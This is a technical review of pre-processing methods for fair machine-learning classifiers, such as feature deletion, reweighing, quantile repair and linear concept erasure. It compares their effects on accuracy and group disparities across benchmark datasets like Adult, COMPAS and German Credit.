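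One comparison used two causal graphs for the Adult dataset, which differ in whether sex influences occupation or the reverse. Dropping hours worked and marital status widened the gap in true positive rates by 15 points on data from one graph, while every deletion tested on data from the other narrowed it, by up to 13 points. An analyst who finds that a deletion narrows the gap on one dataset therefore cannot assume that it will do so on next year's data.

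The tools also differed in their effect on accuracy. With logistic regression on the generated data, a tool that keeps every feature with a statistically significant link to the label lowered accuracy by at most about 1 point. A tool that keeps only the top 10% of features lowered it by up to 9 points on Adult. On the original datasets, none of the three tools changed the F1 score, which combines precision and the true positive rate, by more than 0.01. The F1 score is a safer guide here than the accuracy changes Monjezi and colleagues report for those datasets, because many of those accuracy figures are identical to the fairness figures beside them and may be copying errors.

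Sharma used 2018 Folktables data to measure how removing one strong predictor, education, affected a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000 a year in California. The proxy test flagged education because of the people without a high-school diploma. About 29% of them belonged to the census category "some other race alone", compared with 11.7% of everyone in the data. Removing education lowered the model's AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. Altering the feature instead of deleting it avoided part of that loss.

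A loss of 0.9 points is small for a feature so closely linked to income, probably because other features, such as occupation, contain much of the same information. The evidence that education is a proxy is also weak. Most people without a diploma belonged to other groups, and the test flagged the feature only because Sharma set B at 3. Education would have passed easily at 19, the value used for the artificial data.

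### Is education a reason or a proxy?

Whether a lender should drop a feature like education depends on what counts as a proxy. According to Sharma, the US Federal Reserve has used a narrow definition, under which a proxy predicts the outcome only through its association with a group. An analyst can test for this by checking whether the feature still predicts the outcome within each group. In Lipton and colleagues' hiring experiment, hair length was a proxy in this sense because it was unrelated to the job among women and among men. If better-educated people earn more within every racial group, education is not a proxy under this definition, even if some groups are more educated than others.

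Sharma objects that the narrow definition depends on the outcome, so the same feature can be a proxy in one model and not in another. It also ignores how strongly the feature reveals the group. Under Sharma's own definition, a feature is a proxy if some of its values identify group members, whatever the model predicts. In the example of the invented lender, the loyalty card and the public-sector job both predict repayment equally well for men and women, so neither is a proxy in the narrow sense. But both are nine times as common among women as among men, so Sharma's test flags them at any B up to 9.

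The broad definition covers features that a model could use to single out a group, but it also covers ordinary qualifications. Sharma therefore leaves room for judgment in choosing B, and suggests using as reference points features such as credit scores, which lenders generally accept as legitimate even though they differ between demographic groups. Choosing B this way makes the test consistent with current practice but cannot show that the practice is fair. Sharma works for Upstart, a lending marketplace that funded the research and has applied for patents on the methods.

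An argument for keeping education as a feature is that it reflects skills that matter for the outcome, and that excluding it treats differently qualified people as if they were the same. An argument for dropping it is that groups have had unequal access to schooling, so a model that rewards education passes on that disadvantage. Showing that education predicts income within each group does not answer this objection, and if the labels are also biased, measured accuracy is a poor way to decide. Independence tests do not settle the question either. SeqSel, for example, keeps education if the analyst declares it admissible and otherwise may reject it.

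US law does not settle how strongly a feature must be linked to a group before using it counts as disparate treatment. Sharma adds that when creditworthiness differs between groups, combinations of features that reveal the group are probably essential for predicting creditworthiness. A lender that removed every such combination would lose much of its ability to predict repayment, so Sharma recommends also checking the model's decisions for disparate impact.

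## Relabeling, reweighing and resampling the training data

An organization can keep every feature and instead change the training records so that positive labels are equally common in each group. Kamiran and Calders developed four ways to do this. All four need the sensitive attribute during training, but the finished classifier can work without it. In their experiments, these methods mostly gave better combinations of accuracy and fairness than dropping the features most correlated with the sensitive attribute.

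### Four methods on ten job applicants

In Kamiran and Calders's example, an employer hired four of five men and two of five women, a gap of 40 percentage points. Two of the methods choose which records to change by using a naive Bayes model to estimate each applicant's probability of getting the job.

| Group and outcome | Estimated probabilities | Weight | Records after resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
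| Women, hired | 93%, 76% | 1.5 | 3 instead of 2 |
| Women, rejected | 40%, 2%, 2% | 0.67 | 2 instead of 3 |
| Men, hired | 98%, 98%, 89%, 69% | 0.75 | 3 instead of 4 |
| Men, rejected | 30% | 2 | 2 instead of 1 |

Massaging changes labels. It promotes some rejected women to "hired" and demotes the same number of hired men, which keeps the overall hiring rate constant. The number of changes in each group is

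M = gap × (number of women) × (number of men) / (total number of people)

Here M = 0.4 × 5 × 5 / 10 = 1. Massaging relabels the least clear-cut cases first, so it promotes the woman at 40% and demotes the man at 69%. Three people in each group then have positive labels.

Reweighing leaves the labels alone and gives each record a weight, which determines how much it counts in training:

W(a, y) = P(A = a) × P(Y = y) / P(A = a, Y = y)

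The numerator is the share of records that would have this group and label if group and label were independent, and the denominator is the actual share. For hired women, the weight is 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.2 = 1.5. When every record is weighted this way, each group counts as three hired and two rejected applicants.

Some learning algorithms cannot use weights, so the two sampling methods copy and delete records to get the same proportions. Uniform sampling chooses the records at random, while preferential sampling chooses those closest to the boundary between hiring and rejection, because Kamiran and Calders expect discrimination to affect borderline cases most. In the example, preferential sampling copies the hired woman at 76% and the rejected man at 30%, and deletes the rejected woman at 40% and the hired man at 69%.

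### From balanced data to balanced predictions

Removing the gap from the training labels does not necessarily remove it from the predictions. In the benchmark by Oldfield and colleagues, reweighing reduced the gap in labels to zero on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, as its formula ensures on any dataset. *Achieving non-discrimination in prediction* (2017) points out that a classifier's errors can introduce a new gap and proposes adjusting the classifier after changing the labels.

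If a classifier can use the sensitive attribute and learns the weighted probabilities exactly, reweighing has the same effect as setting a separate threshold for each group. In the hiring example, the weights multiply every woman's odds of a positive label by 1.5 / 0.67, or 2.25, and every man's by 0.75 / 2, or 0.375, so the ranking within each group stays the same. The classifier therefore selects women whose original probability was above 31% and men whose original probability was above 73%.

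These thresholds depend only on base rates, so they may not equalize hiring rates or minimize the loss of accuracy. With Adult's base rates, they would be about 28% for women and 58% for men. Under the formula for the best thresholds, if the women's threshold falls by 22 points, the men's should rise by 11, not 8.

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, adjust the weights until the classifier's predictions are balanced across groups. Their algorithm trains a classifier and measures the gap between groups in its predictions. If a group receives too few positive predictions, the algorithm gives more weight to the group's positive examples and less to its negative ones, then retrains. They prove that under one model of label bias, training on the weighted data is equivalent to training on unbiased labels with a slightly different mix of people.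 They also see a legal advantage over relabeling, because training on changed labels could count as using falsified data.

### Kamiran and Calders's experiments

Kamiran and Calders tested their methods on the Adult dataset, on 60,420 records from a Dutch census and on crime data for 1,994 US communities. They used five classifiers: naive Bayes, a decision tree, and nearest-neighbor classifiers that use the 1, 3 or 7 most similar records. In ten-fold cross-validation, they changed the training data and measured accuracy on unaltered test data. They did not tune the classifiers, so the baselines may have been weaker than necessary.

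With preferential sampling, the decision tree's gap on Adult fell from 16.48 to 3.32 percentage points, and its accuracy fell from 86.05% to 84.3%. The tree could use sex to make these predictions, but Kamiran and Calders report very similar results when it could not. Under their formula, narrowing the gap this much by reversing predictions at random would lower accuracy by about 3.1 points, or 4.2 if the overall positive rate had to stay the same. Preferential sampling lowered accuracy by only 1.75 points because it starts with borderline cases.

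The loss is still larger than it looks, because predicting a low income for everyone in the Adult dataset is already 76% accurate. The original tree improved on that by about 10 points, and preferential sampling eliminated nearly a fifth of this improvement.

The gap also fell sharply for other classifiers. For a seven-nearest-neighbor classifier, preferential sampling cut it from 17.93 points to 0.11. Across the classifiers, massaging and preferential sampling gave the best combinations of accuracy and fairness, while reweighing and uniform sampling did somewhat less well.

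Kamiran and Calders compared their methods with a baseline that drops sex and then, one at a time, the features most correlated with it. On Adult, almost all combinations of their methods and classifiers beat this baseline, and the results on the other two datasets were similar. This is probably because dropping a feature also discards what it reveals about differences within each group. Occupation, for example, may help predict income among women and among men. Reweighing preserves those patterns and changes only how common positive labels are in each group. However, the comparison did not include methods that also consider how useful a feature is for predicting the label.

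### Why the classifier matters

Massaging reduces both the gap and the accuracy more when the classifier is unstable, meaning that its predictions can change a lot after small changes to the training data. Decision trees are unstable, while naive Bayes is more stable because it averages over many records.

Kamiran and Calders tested this explanation with nearest-neighbor classifiers. Relabeling a record changes the prediction if the classifier uses only that record, but rarely changes the majority if it uses 19. As they raised the number of neighbors from 1 to 19, both accuracy and the remaining gap increased. They recommend an unstable classifier if narrowing the gap is the priority, and a stable one if accuracy matters more.

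*Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reports a different pattern for reweighing, which affected logistic regression and neural networks more than tree-based models. The two findings are probably compatible. Massaging changes individual labels near the boundary, which unstable classifiers are sensitive to. Reweighing shifts the odds for a whole group, which logistic regression can learn easily when group membership is an input.

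### Harm that accuracy does not reveal

Ionescu and colleagues simulated a medical prediction task with correct labels. They generated 3,000 datasets of 10,000 people for each of six combinations of group sizes and rates of the condition in each group. With logistic regression, reweighing roughly halved the gap in positive predictions between groups. It changed overall accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points for all six types of classifier.

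Yet reweighing made predictions worse for some patients. In one case, a minority made up a fifth of the population, and the condition affected 13.5% of the minority and 10% of the majority. After reweighing, logistic regression missed 36.8% of the minority's cases, up from 30.7%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 minority members. The gap between the groups' miss rates narrowed, but about three-quarters of the narrowing came from missing more cases in the minority. Reweighing affects smaller groups more because the overall rate of the condition is closer to the majority's rate, so it has to move the minority's odds further.

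Overall accuracy barely changed because the affected people were borderline cases. In this minority, reweighing reversed predictions for people whose probability of having the condition was between 50% and about 56%, so the reversals corrected almost as many predictions as they made wrong. But accuracy gives a missed illness and a false alarm equal weight, and patients may not consider them equally bad. An organization that finds no loss of accuracy after reweighing should therefore also check each group's error rates.

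The simulated classifiers could use group membership directly, and the other features contained no proxies for it. Ionescu and colleagues caution that reweighing may have different effects when a classifier has to infer the group.

*Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (2025) reports that reweighing made classifiers trained once on a fixed dataset perform worse in every scenario. It ranked second for fairness in 9 of 16 cases, but the improvements were modest. With online classifiers, which keep learning as new records arrive, reweighing improved fairness in most cases without a substantial loss of performance.

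### Private synthetic data

Organizations that cannot share personal records sometimes release artificial ones with similar statistical patterns. The generator can add random noise to satisfy differential privacy, which guarantees that changing one person's record multiplies the probability of any result by at most e^ε. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy but usually less useful data.

Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, tested fairness methods on such data, with values of ε from 0.05 to 20. They used Adult, COMPAS, Folktables income data from Utah and an artificial dataset. They trained three types of classifier on synthetic records, with 20 random seeds each, and tested them on real records.

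Reweighing was the most stable of the three pre-processing methods. It narrowed the gap in positive predictions more than the gap in true positive rates, and it lowered accuracy. The benefits of pre-processing depended little on ε. For reweighing, this may be because the weights require only the number of records with each combination of group and label, and these counts can remain fairly accurate despite the noise.

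Post-processing usually did better. Angelozzi and Arcolezi combined performance and fairness into a single score,

√(½(1 − U)² + ½m²)

where U is accuracy or the F1 score, m is the gap in positive predictions or true positive rates, and lower scores are better. The better of two post-processing methods beat the best of the three pre-processing methods in 72.8% of 11,088 comparisons. The average difference in score was only 0.02, and a different weighting of performance and fairness could change the result.

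In the main experiments, the post-processing methods were also tuned on real records, but they kept their advantage when Angelozzi and Arcolezi replaced those records with private synthetic ones. However, these methods require each person's group membership to make decisions, so an organization that isn't allowed to use that information may still prefer reweighing.

### Deleting suspect training examples

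Another approach is to delete the training records that appear to cause unfair predictions. Verma, Ernst and Just (2021), in *Removing biased data to improve fairness and accuracy*, do this in four steps:

1. Train a model, then generate pairs of artificial people who differ only in the sensitive attribute. Find the pairs for which the model makes different predictions.
2. In each of these pairs, assume that the less confident prediction is the unfair one.
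3. Rank the training records by how much they contributed to the unfair predictions, using a statistical estimate called an influence function.
4. Delete the highest-ranked records, 1% of the data at a time, and retrain the model. Stop when the share of pairs with different predictions no longer falls.

The researchers tested the method on eight tasks, with 240 neural network configurations per task. The most accurate networks averaged 93% after deletion, compared with 84% for networks trained on all the data. However, they had also removed from the test data every record that the method deleted in any run. They argue that a model should be judged only on fair decisions.

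The gain in accuracy from deletion is hard to interpret because the method may also delete people who are merely difficult to predict. On one task, predicting whether defendants would reoffend, the best accuracy rose from 77% to 100%, which is implausible for real defendants. The experiment therefore does not show that deletion improves accuracy on unaltered data. Other methods also equalized positive predictions better than deletion did. Among the most accurate networks, the average gap was 22 points without an intervention, 14 with deletion, 7.3 with preferential sampling and 2.4 with massaging.

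*DIVINE* (2021) reports a smaller trade-off on COMPAS. Deleting the 10% of training records that contributed most to unfairness reduced unfairness by almost 70% and accuracy by 2%. But these figures come from the training data, so they may not hold for new defendants.

*Fairway* (2020) instead trains a separate model for each group and deletes the records on which the models disagree. Knowing the group could change the prediction for these records, so deleting them may remove real differences between groups as well as biased decisions. If this would delete too many records, *Fairway* recommends relabeling them to match similar records.

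Deletion can also make a dataset look fairer by removing a whole group. Duong and Conrad (2024), in *Trusting Fair Data*, therefore require every group to remain represented and search for subsets that balance fairness against the number of records lost. MIT's *Researchers reduce bias in AI models while preserving or improving accuracy* describes a method that instead aims to reduce errors in minority groups by deleting the examples that contribute most to those errors. It maintains overall accuracy while deleting far fewer records than methods that balance the dataset.

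## Transforming features so they no longer reveal the group

An organization can alter a feature's values to remove what they reveal about the group and keep the rest, instead of deleting the feature. If the altered features, taken together, are independent of the sensitive attribute, any classifier that uses only those features satisfies demographic parity, and Zhao and Gordon's lower limit on error applies. Many methods provide a weaker guarantee, and some hide the group only from linear classifiers. If such a method seems not to reduce accuracy, this may be because a stronger classifier can still recover the group.

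### Quantile repair on six test scores

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, proposed repairing one feature at a time. Their method finds a person's rank within their own group, looks up the value at that rank in every group, and moves the person's value toward the median of those values. With two groups, the median is the midpoint. If x is the value of someone in group a, then

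repaired value = (1 − λ)x + λM(Fₐ(x))

Here Fₐ(x) is the person's rank, meaning the share of group a with values no higher than x. M gives the median value at that rank, and λ is the amount of repair, from 0 for none to 1 for full repair. Suppose three women and three men take a hiring test:

| Applicant | Original score | Half repair | Full repair | Would do the job well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman 1 | 60 | 55 | 50 | No |
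| Woman 2 | 70 | 67.5 | 65 | Yes |
| Woman 3 | 95 | 87.5 | 80 | Yes |
| Man 1 | 40 | 45 | 50 | No |
| Man 2 | 60 | 62.5 | 65 | No |
| Man 3 | 65 | 72.5 | 80 | Yes |

With the original scores, a threshold of 62 selects exactly the three people who would do the job well. After half repair, a threshold of 65 selects the same three, so neither accuracy nor the gap in hiring rates changes. Full repair removes the difference between the groups and preserves the ranking within each group, so the second woman and the second man have the same score and the employer has to treat them alike. Hiring rates are then equal at any threshold, but at least one of the six decisions is wrong.

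The employer has to know an applicant's sex to repair their score. Hiring everyone with a repaired score of at least 60 means hiring women who originally scored at least 70 and men who originally scored at least 60. For a single feature, full repair therefore amounts to a separate threshold for each group, and it may raise the same legal problem. Feldman and colleagues suggest that an organization can rank people within another category instead. For example, the University of Texas admits the top 10% of students from every high school in the state, and the school a student attends correlates with race.

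Feldman and colleagues tested repair with a linear classifier and measured balanced accuracy. On Adult, full repair for sex lowered it from about 74% to 72%. Repair only works on features whose values have a natural order, so they first dropped the others, and the 2-point loss does not include any accuracy lost in that step. On German Credit, full repair for age lowered balanced accuracy from about 72% to 50%, no better than chance. This is surprising, because repair preserves the ranking within each age group. The dataset's small size may partly explain the drop, since the test set had only about 330 people.

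### Features that reveal the group in combination

Features repaired one at a time can still reveal the group when combined. Suppose applicants take two tests, and half the women and half the men get a high result on each. Quantile repair would change nothing. But if each woman gets the same result on both tests, and each man gets one high result and one low one, the two results together reveal everyone's sex. An employer who hires people with two high results will hire half the women and none of the men.

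Orthogonalization has the same weakness. It uses regression to predict each feature from the sensitive attribute and then subtracts the prediction. With two groups, this means subtracting each group's average. On the six test scores, this gives the women −15, −5 and 20, and the men −15, 5 and 10. The averages are now equal, but we can still tell that anyone with a score above 15 is a woman.

*An algorithm for removing sensitive information* (Johndrow and Lum, 2017) adjusts the features in sequence. For the first feature, it finds a person's rank within their group and substitutes the value at that rank in the whole population. For each later feature, it ranks the person among people in the same group with the same adjusted values so far, using regression models to estimate the ranks. If those models are correct, the adjusted features are jointly independent of the group. In the example of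 the two tests, the second result becomes a coin toss, because sex and the first result already determine it.

Transforming features with few possible values requires some randomness. Suppose two groups are equally large, and 20% of one and 40% of the other have a juvenile record. To bring both to 30%, the method randomly gives a record to one in eight people without one in the first group, and removes the record from a quarter of those with one in the second. Johndrow and Lum create 50 versions of the dataset by default and average the predictions, so that no individual's result depends on a single draw.

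They applied the method to the Broward County records behind COMPAS, removing information about race from age, sex and four measures of criminal history. A random forest that merely left out race predicted much higher risks for Black defendants. After the adjustment, the distributions of predicted risk were nearly the same for each race, and AUC fell only from 0.72 to 0.71. However, at a threshold of 0.5, the false positive rate fell from 24% to 18% for Black defendants but rose from 13% to 22% for white defendants and from 12% to 19% for Hispanic defendants.

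This method also requires knowing each person's group at prediction time. Johndrow and Lum point out two advantages over choosing the top few percent of each group: several organizations can build their own models from one adjusted dataset, and the method can handle a continuous sensitive attribute, such as parents' income. But they advise against automating it, because a poorly fitting regression model leaves information about the group in the data.

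### Representations trained against an adversary

To check whether a dataset could lead to a large gap, Feldman and colleagues try to predict the sensitive attribute from the features. They use the US rule of thumb that a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the most favored group's. Suppose a classifier breaks this rule by selecting 40% of women and more than 50% of men. Guessing that everyone it selects is a man and everyone else is a woman would be wrong for 40% of women and fewer than 50% of men, which gives a balanced error below 45%. So if nothing can predict sex from the features with a balanced error below 45%, no classifier that selects 40% of women can break the rule against them. In practice an analyst can try only some classifiers, and a stronger one might predict sex more accurately.

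Adversarial training builds a similar check into the learning process. One neural network, the encoder, turns the features into a new representation. A second network predicts the label from this representation, and a third, the adversary, predicts the group. The first two learn to minimize

error in predicting Y − λ × error in predicting A

while the adversary learns to reduce its own error. The encoder uses only the features, so the finished classifier does not need the sensitive attribute. If even the best possible adversary could do no better than chance, the representation would be independent of A. A real adversary may simply be too weak, and He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, cite research in which the attribute remained recoverable after adversarial removal.

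The encoder also discards information about the label if that information helps the adversary predict the group. This may explain why adversarial training did poorly in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Improving the Fairness of Image Classification Models* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), which compared 13 fairness methods on three image datasets, using the same network design and repeating each experiment 10 times. Of the six methods that act during training, adversarial training had the lowest accuracy on every dataset. It also left the largest gaps by the table's measure, the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates, in percentage points.

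| Prediction and sensitive attribute | Adversarial training | Other five training-time methods |
|---|---|---|
| Blond hair, gender | 33.7 | 6.8 to 25.8 |
| Gender, age | 56.0 | 16.1 to 44.8 |
| Gender, race | 22.2 | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| Type of object, color or grayscale image | 16.3 | 0.6 to 10.2 |

The method with the smallest gaps in the last two rows gives each group its own output layer on top of shared features, so it uses the group instead of hiding it. Yang, Jiang and colleagues conclude that removing sensitive information from a network may not be an effective way to make it fairer. Their results apply to only one version of adversarial training. They compared it with other fairness methods, so the results do not show how much accuracy it lost relative to an ordinary network. In Zhao and Gordon's experiment on Adult, a moderate adversarial penalty lowered accuracy by less than one point.

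### Erasing a concept from embeddings

Many classifiers of text and images start from an embedding, which is a list of several hundred numbers that a large neural network produces to represent each text or image. *LEACE* (2023) introduces a way to remove a concept such as gender from existing embeddings without retraining the network. It proves that no linear classifier can predict the group better than a constant guess, under any of the usual (convex) measures of error, if and only if every group has the same average embedding. The method makes the averages equal while changing the embeddings as little as possible:

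1. Rescale the embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction and the directions are uncorrelated.
2. Remove the direction in which the groups' averages differ. With two groups there is only one.
3. Reverse the rescaling.

The analyst needs the sensitive attribute to find this direction, but can then apply the same formula to new people without knowing their group. A linear classifier can no longer use any information about the label that lay along the removed direction.

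*LEACE* tests the method on short biographies, predicting each person's profession from embeddings produced by the language model BERT. Erasing gender from the embeddings lowered accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3% and cut the typical gap in true positive rates between women and men from 19.8 points to 8.4. Refitting the classifier to the erased embeddings raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 15.8 points, undoing about two-thirds of the improvement in fairness.

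The guarantee covers only average scores, so decisions can still differ between groups. In the example of the two tests, women and men have the same average result on each test, so the method would change nothing. Yet a linear rule that adds up the two results and hires everyone with the maximum total hires only women. A decision tree could identify everyone's sex by checking whether the two results match.

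Erasing a concept can greatly reduce a model's performance if the model relies on that concept. In another experiment, removing linear information about parts of speech from every layer of LLaMA 7B, a language model, raised its error in predicting text from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing the same number of random directions left the error at 0.69.

A later method also preserves the covariance between the embeddings and the label. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) reports that this method tends to keep more accuracy than earlier erasure methods when the label and the concept are strongly correlated, on biographies and on toxic text in several languages. But according to He and colleagues, it leads to the same predictions as LEACE if the analyst fully retrains a linear classifier without regularization (a penalty on large weights).

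### Linear erasure and stronger classifiers

He and colleagues tested linear erasure on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung while hiding whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. A collapsed lung appears in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. The table gives AUCs. Its last column is for the researchers' variant of LEACE, which equalizes the groups' averages separately among patients with and without a collapsed lung.

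| What the classifier predicts | Original embeddings | After LEACE | After erasure within each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Chest tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

The neural network's AUC fell by just 0.021, but this doesn't show that hiding the tube barely reduces accuracy, because much of the information about the tube was still there. A linear classifier tested on the data used to fit the eraser had an AUC of exactly 0.5 for the tube, as the theorem guarantees, while a stronger one reached 0.804 on new images. Similarly, across 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of celebrities, linear classifiers predicted the erased attribute on new images with an average AUC of about 0.54 to 0.55, and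 neural networks with 0.86 to 0.90. To find out whether a removal worked, an analyst should therefore measure proxy strength on new data with a classifier at least as strong as any that people will use.

The linear classifier's loss is large because the base rates differ. Suppose a score averages 1 for patients with a collapsed lung and 0 for the others, whether or not they have a tube. Patients with tubes then average 0.88 and those without average 0.11. To equalize these averages, the score must fall by 0.77 for patients with tubes relative to patients without tubes who have the same diagnosis. A patient with both a tube and a collapsed lung then scores only 0.23 more than a patient with neither. He and colleagues prove that if the base rates differ, no useful linear score can have equal group averages both overall and among people with the same label. This is the same conflict as the one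 between demographic parity and equalized odds, but for average scores.

They also derive a way to estimate the loss before erasing anything. If the classifier is equally good within each group, and scores follow bell curves with equal spread, the AUC for distinguishing positive cases in the group with the higher base rate from negative cases in the other group becomes

Φ((1 − d) × Φ⁻¹(AUC within groups))

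Here d is the difference in base rates, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. With an AUC of 0.90 within groups and d = 0.77, the result is about 0.62. On the X-rays, a fuller version of this formula predicted that comparisons between patients with and without tubes would lower the linear classifier's overall AUC by 0.146, and the actual drop was 0.128. The formula greatly overestimates the loss for neural networks, which can still use information that linear erasure leaves behind.

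Erasing within each diagnosis avoided about three-quarters of the linear classifier's loss and left the tube about as hard to detect among patients with the same diagnosis. It made little difference on the celebrity photographs, where most pairs of attributes were only weakly linked. Orthogonalization made the tube easier to detect among patients with the same diagnosis than no treatment did, raising a neural network's AUC by 0.066 to 0.142 across three embedding models. Subtracting each group's average also subtracts the part of the difference that comes from the diagnosis, which shifts patients with tubes away from others with the same diagnosis.

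*LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without damaging the data, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail.

### Removing only the unfair paths

A less demanding goal is to remove only the influence of the sensitive attribute that an organization considers unfair. *CausalPre* (Zheng, Jiang and Tan, 2025) lets the attribute affect the label only through admissible features, as in the causal selection algorithms described earlier. In the paper's example, past employers hiring for manual labor preferred men regardless of strength. If strength is admissible, the corrected data keep the real relationship between sex and strength but make hiring depend on strength alone, so men may still be hired more often.

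CausalPre does not require a causal graph. It generates a new training dataset in two steps:

1. Divide the features, including the sensitive ones, into small overlapping sets of closely related features, and draw new records that preserve the relationships within each set.
2. Draw each record's label using only the features most closely related to it, chosen from those that are admissible or have nothing to do with the sensitive attribute.

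The new features can still reveal the group, but the group no longer helps predict the new labels once the chosen features are known. A classifier that learns this pattern does not need the sensitive attribute at prediction time, and the analyst can test the classifier on unaltered records.

Zheng and colleagues tested the method on Census-KDD, a dataset of 196,130 people with 28 attributes. They measured discrimination by comparing the groups' odds of a positive prediction among people with the same admissible features. The method reduced discrimination by 77% for logistic regression, 69% for random forests and 59% for neural networks, and AUC fell by less than 0.7% in each case. They suggest the reduction was smaller for the stronger models because these pick up more correlations, including spurious ones.

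The small loss of accuracy depends on which features the organization declares admissible. The classifier can still use the information those features carry about the label, and any gap in positive predictions that they produce remains. The results are therefore not comparable with those of quantile repair, which aims to remove the whole gap. A variant called CausalPre+ mixes the original and corrected distributions for organizations that want to give up less accuracy. On Adult and Census-KDD, where the label depends more strongly on the sensitive attributes, even a mixture with 99% of the weight on the corrected distribution could leave some discrimination.

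## How the cost differs between datasets and classifiers

The same fairness method can lower accuracy by several points on one dataset and leave it unchanged on another. When Ling and colleagues selected features with FairCFS, logistic regression lost 10.4 points of accuracy on COMPAS and none on the school data. Base rates, group sizes, proxy strength and sample size predict the measured losses poorly on the usual benchmarks, although they should explain much of this variation. The loss also depends on the classifier, because a flexible one can often reconstruct a deleted attribute from its proxies where a simple one may not.

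### Two early comparisons

Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018), in *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, tested several fairness methods on identically prepared data. They used Adult, German Credit, two versions of COMPAS and promotion records for 118 firefighters, with ten random splits of each. No method was consistently the most accurate or the fairest, and the fairness results varied surprisingly from split to split. Schelter and colleagues later argued that a lack of tuning often causes such variation.

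The coding of the sensitive attribute also affected accuracy. After quantile repair, support vector machines (classifiers that separate the two labels by the widest margin) were consistently more accurate when the data distinguished only a privileged group from everyone else. Friedler and colleagues suspect this is because finer categories leave fewer people in each group for the repair to rank.

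In *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) ran a much larger comparison. They applied 17 fairness methods to eight tasks, each pairing a dataset with a sensitive attribute. The datasets were Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, a Portuguese bank's marketing records and a US medical survey. For each task they trained logistic regression, a support vector machine, a random forest and four neural networks. One method could not run on two of the tasks, which left 938 combinations of method, task and model. They ran each combination on 50 random splits and compared it with the same model without a fairness method.

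Their headline results are all percentages of "scenarios", but what counts as a scenario changes from one result to the next:

| Result | Percentage | What it is a percentage of |
|---|---|---|
| Performance fell significantly | 53% | The 938 combinations, averaged over 11 performance measures |
| Fairness improved significantly | 46% | The 938 combinations, averaged over 4 fairness measures |
| Performance and fairness both got worse | 25% | 46,900 single runs, each judged by 15 pairs of measures |
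| The best method, Fairway, won | 30% | 840 contests, each for one task, model and pair of measures |

These percentages don't measure how much accuracy was lost. With 50 runs on each side, a significance test can detect a very small drop in accuracy. Chen and colleagues also report that performance fell with a "large effect" in 42% of cases, but they measure effects relative to the variation between runs. On Adult, with about 13,600 people in the test set, sampling alone makes accuracy vary by roughly 0.3 percentage points, so a loss of a quarter of a point can count as large. On German Credit, with 300 people in the test set, a loss has to be about 2 points to count as large.

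The 25% figure needs the most caution. It comes from comparing single runs with the average of the unmodified models, without requiring a significant difference. If the two measures varied independently, a method that did nothing would appear to worsen both in about a quarter of its runs. The averages also depend on which methods the researchers included, and 8 of the 17 were versions of three methods.

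### The pre-processing methods in Chen's comparison

Five of the 17 methods change the data before training, and Fairway combines this with changes to the training process. The table gives each method's average rank among the 17, where 1 is best, and how often it achieved the best trade-off, including ties.

| Method | Rank for accuracy | Rank for equal positive predictions | Best trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|
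| Fairway | 2 | 10 | 30% |
| Quantile repair | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Reweighing | 4 | 5 | 13% |
| Fair-SMOTE, which adds artificial records to balance the groups | 9 | 10 | 6% |
| Optimized pre-processing, which randomly alters features and labels | 10 | 9 | 20% |
| Learned fair representations | 14 | 2 | 10% |

Reweighing lowered performance significantly in 27% of comparisons, the smallest share of any method. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that reweighing leaves the features and labels unchanged. Learned fair representations lowered performance with a large effect in 89% of comparisons, but also improved fairness most often, in 71%.

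That fairness gain is less impressive than it looks. In the benchmark by Oldfield and colleagues, the same method, learned fair representations, changed nearly all the labels on COMPAS and German Credit to a single value. Constant predictions give every group the same rate of positive predictions, but the groups' error rates still differ by the full difference in their base rates. Of all 17 methods, learned fair representations had the best average rank for equal positive predictions and the worst for equal error rates, as nearly constant predictions would.

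### How well a dataset's properties predict the cost

In theory, demographic parity should reduce accuracy most when base rates differ widely between groups and the smaller group makes up a large share of the data. Hiding the group should reduce accuracy more when other features are strong proxies for it, and a small sample should add estimation error. The table lists these properties alongside the accuracy losses from methods that alter the features to hide the group. The proxy strengths for the first three rows come from Ceccon and colleagues, and the group shares and base rates for COMPAS and German Credit come from the public data files.

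| Dataset and sensitive attribute | Records | Smaller group's share | Base-rate gap | sAUC | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 48,842 | 33% | 19 points | 0.93 | 2 points of balanced accuracy |
| COMPAS, race (Black and white defendants) | 5,278 | 40% | 13 points | 0.69 | 0.01 of AUC |
| German Credit, age | 1,000 | 19% | 15 points | 0.79 | 22 points of balanced accuracy |
| Chest X-rays, chest tube | 19,237 | – | 77 points | 0.93 | 0.18 of AUC for a linear classifier, 0.02 for a neural network |

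Kamiran and Calders's formula predicts that a perfect classifier would have to lose 6.4 points of accuracy on Adult to reach demographic parity, about 5 on COMPAS and about 3 on German Credit. German Credit had the smallest predicted loss but by far the largest measured loss, most likely because its sample is small. The X-ray results fit the theory better, since the base-rate gap was very wide and the linear classifier lost a lot of accuracy. The rows differ in method, classifier and accuracy measure, so they show that the prediction fails badly in one case but can't establish how accurate it is in general.

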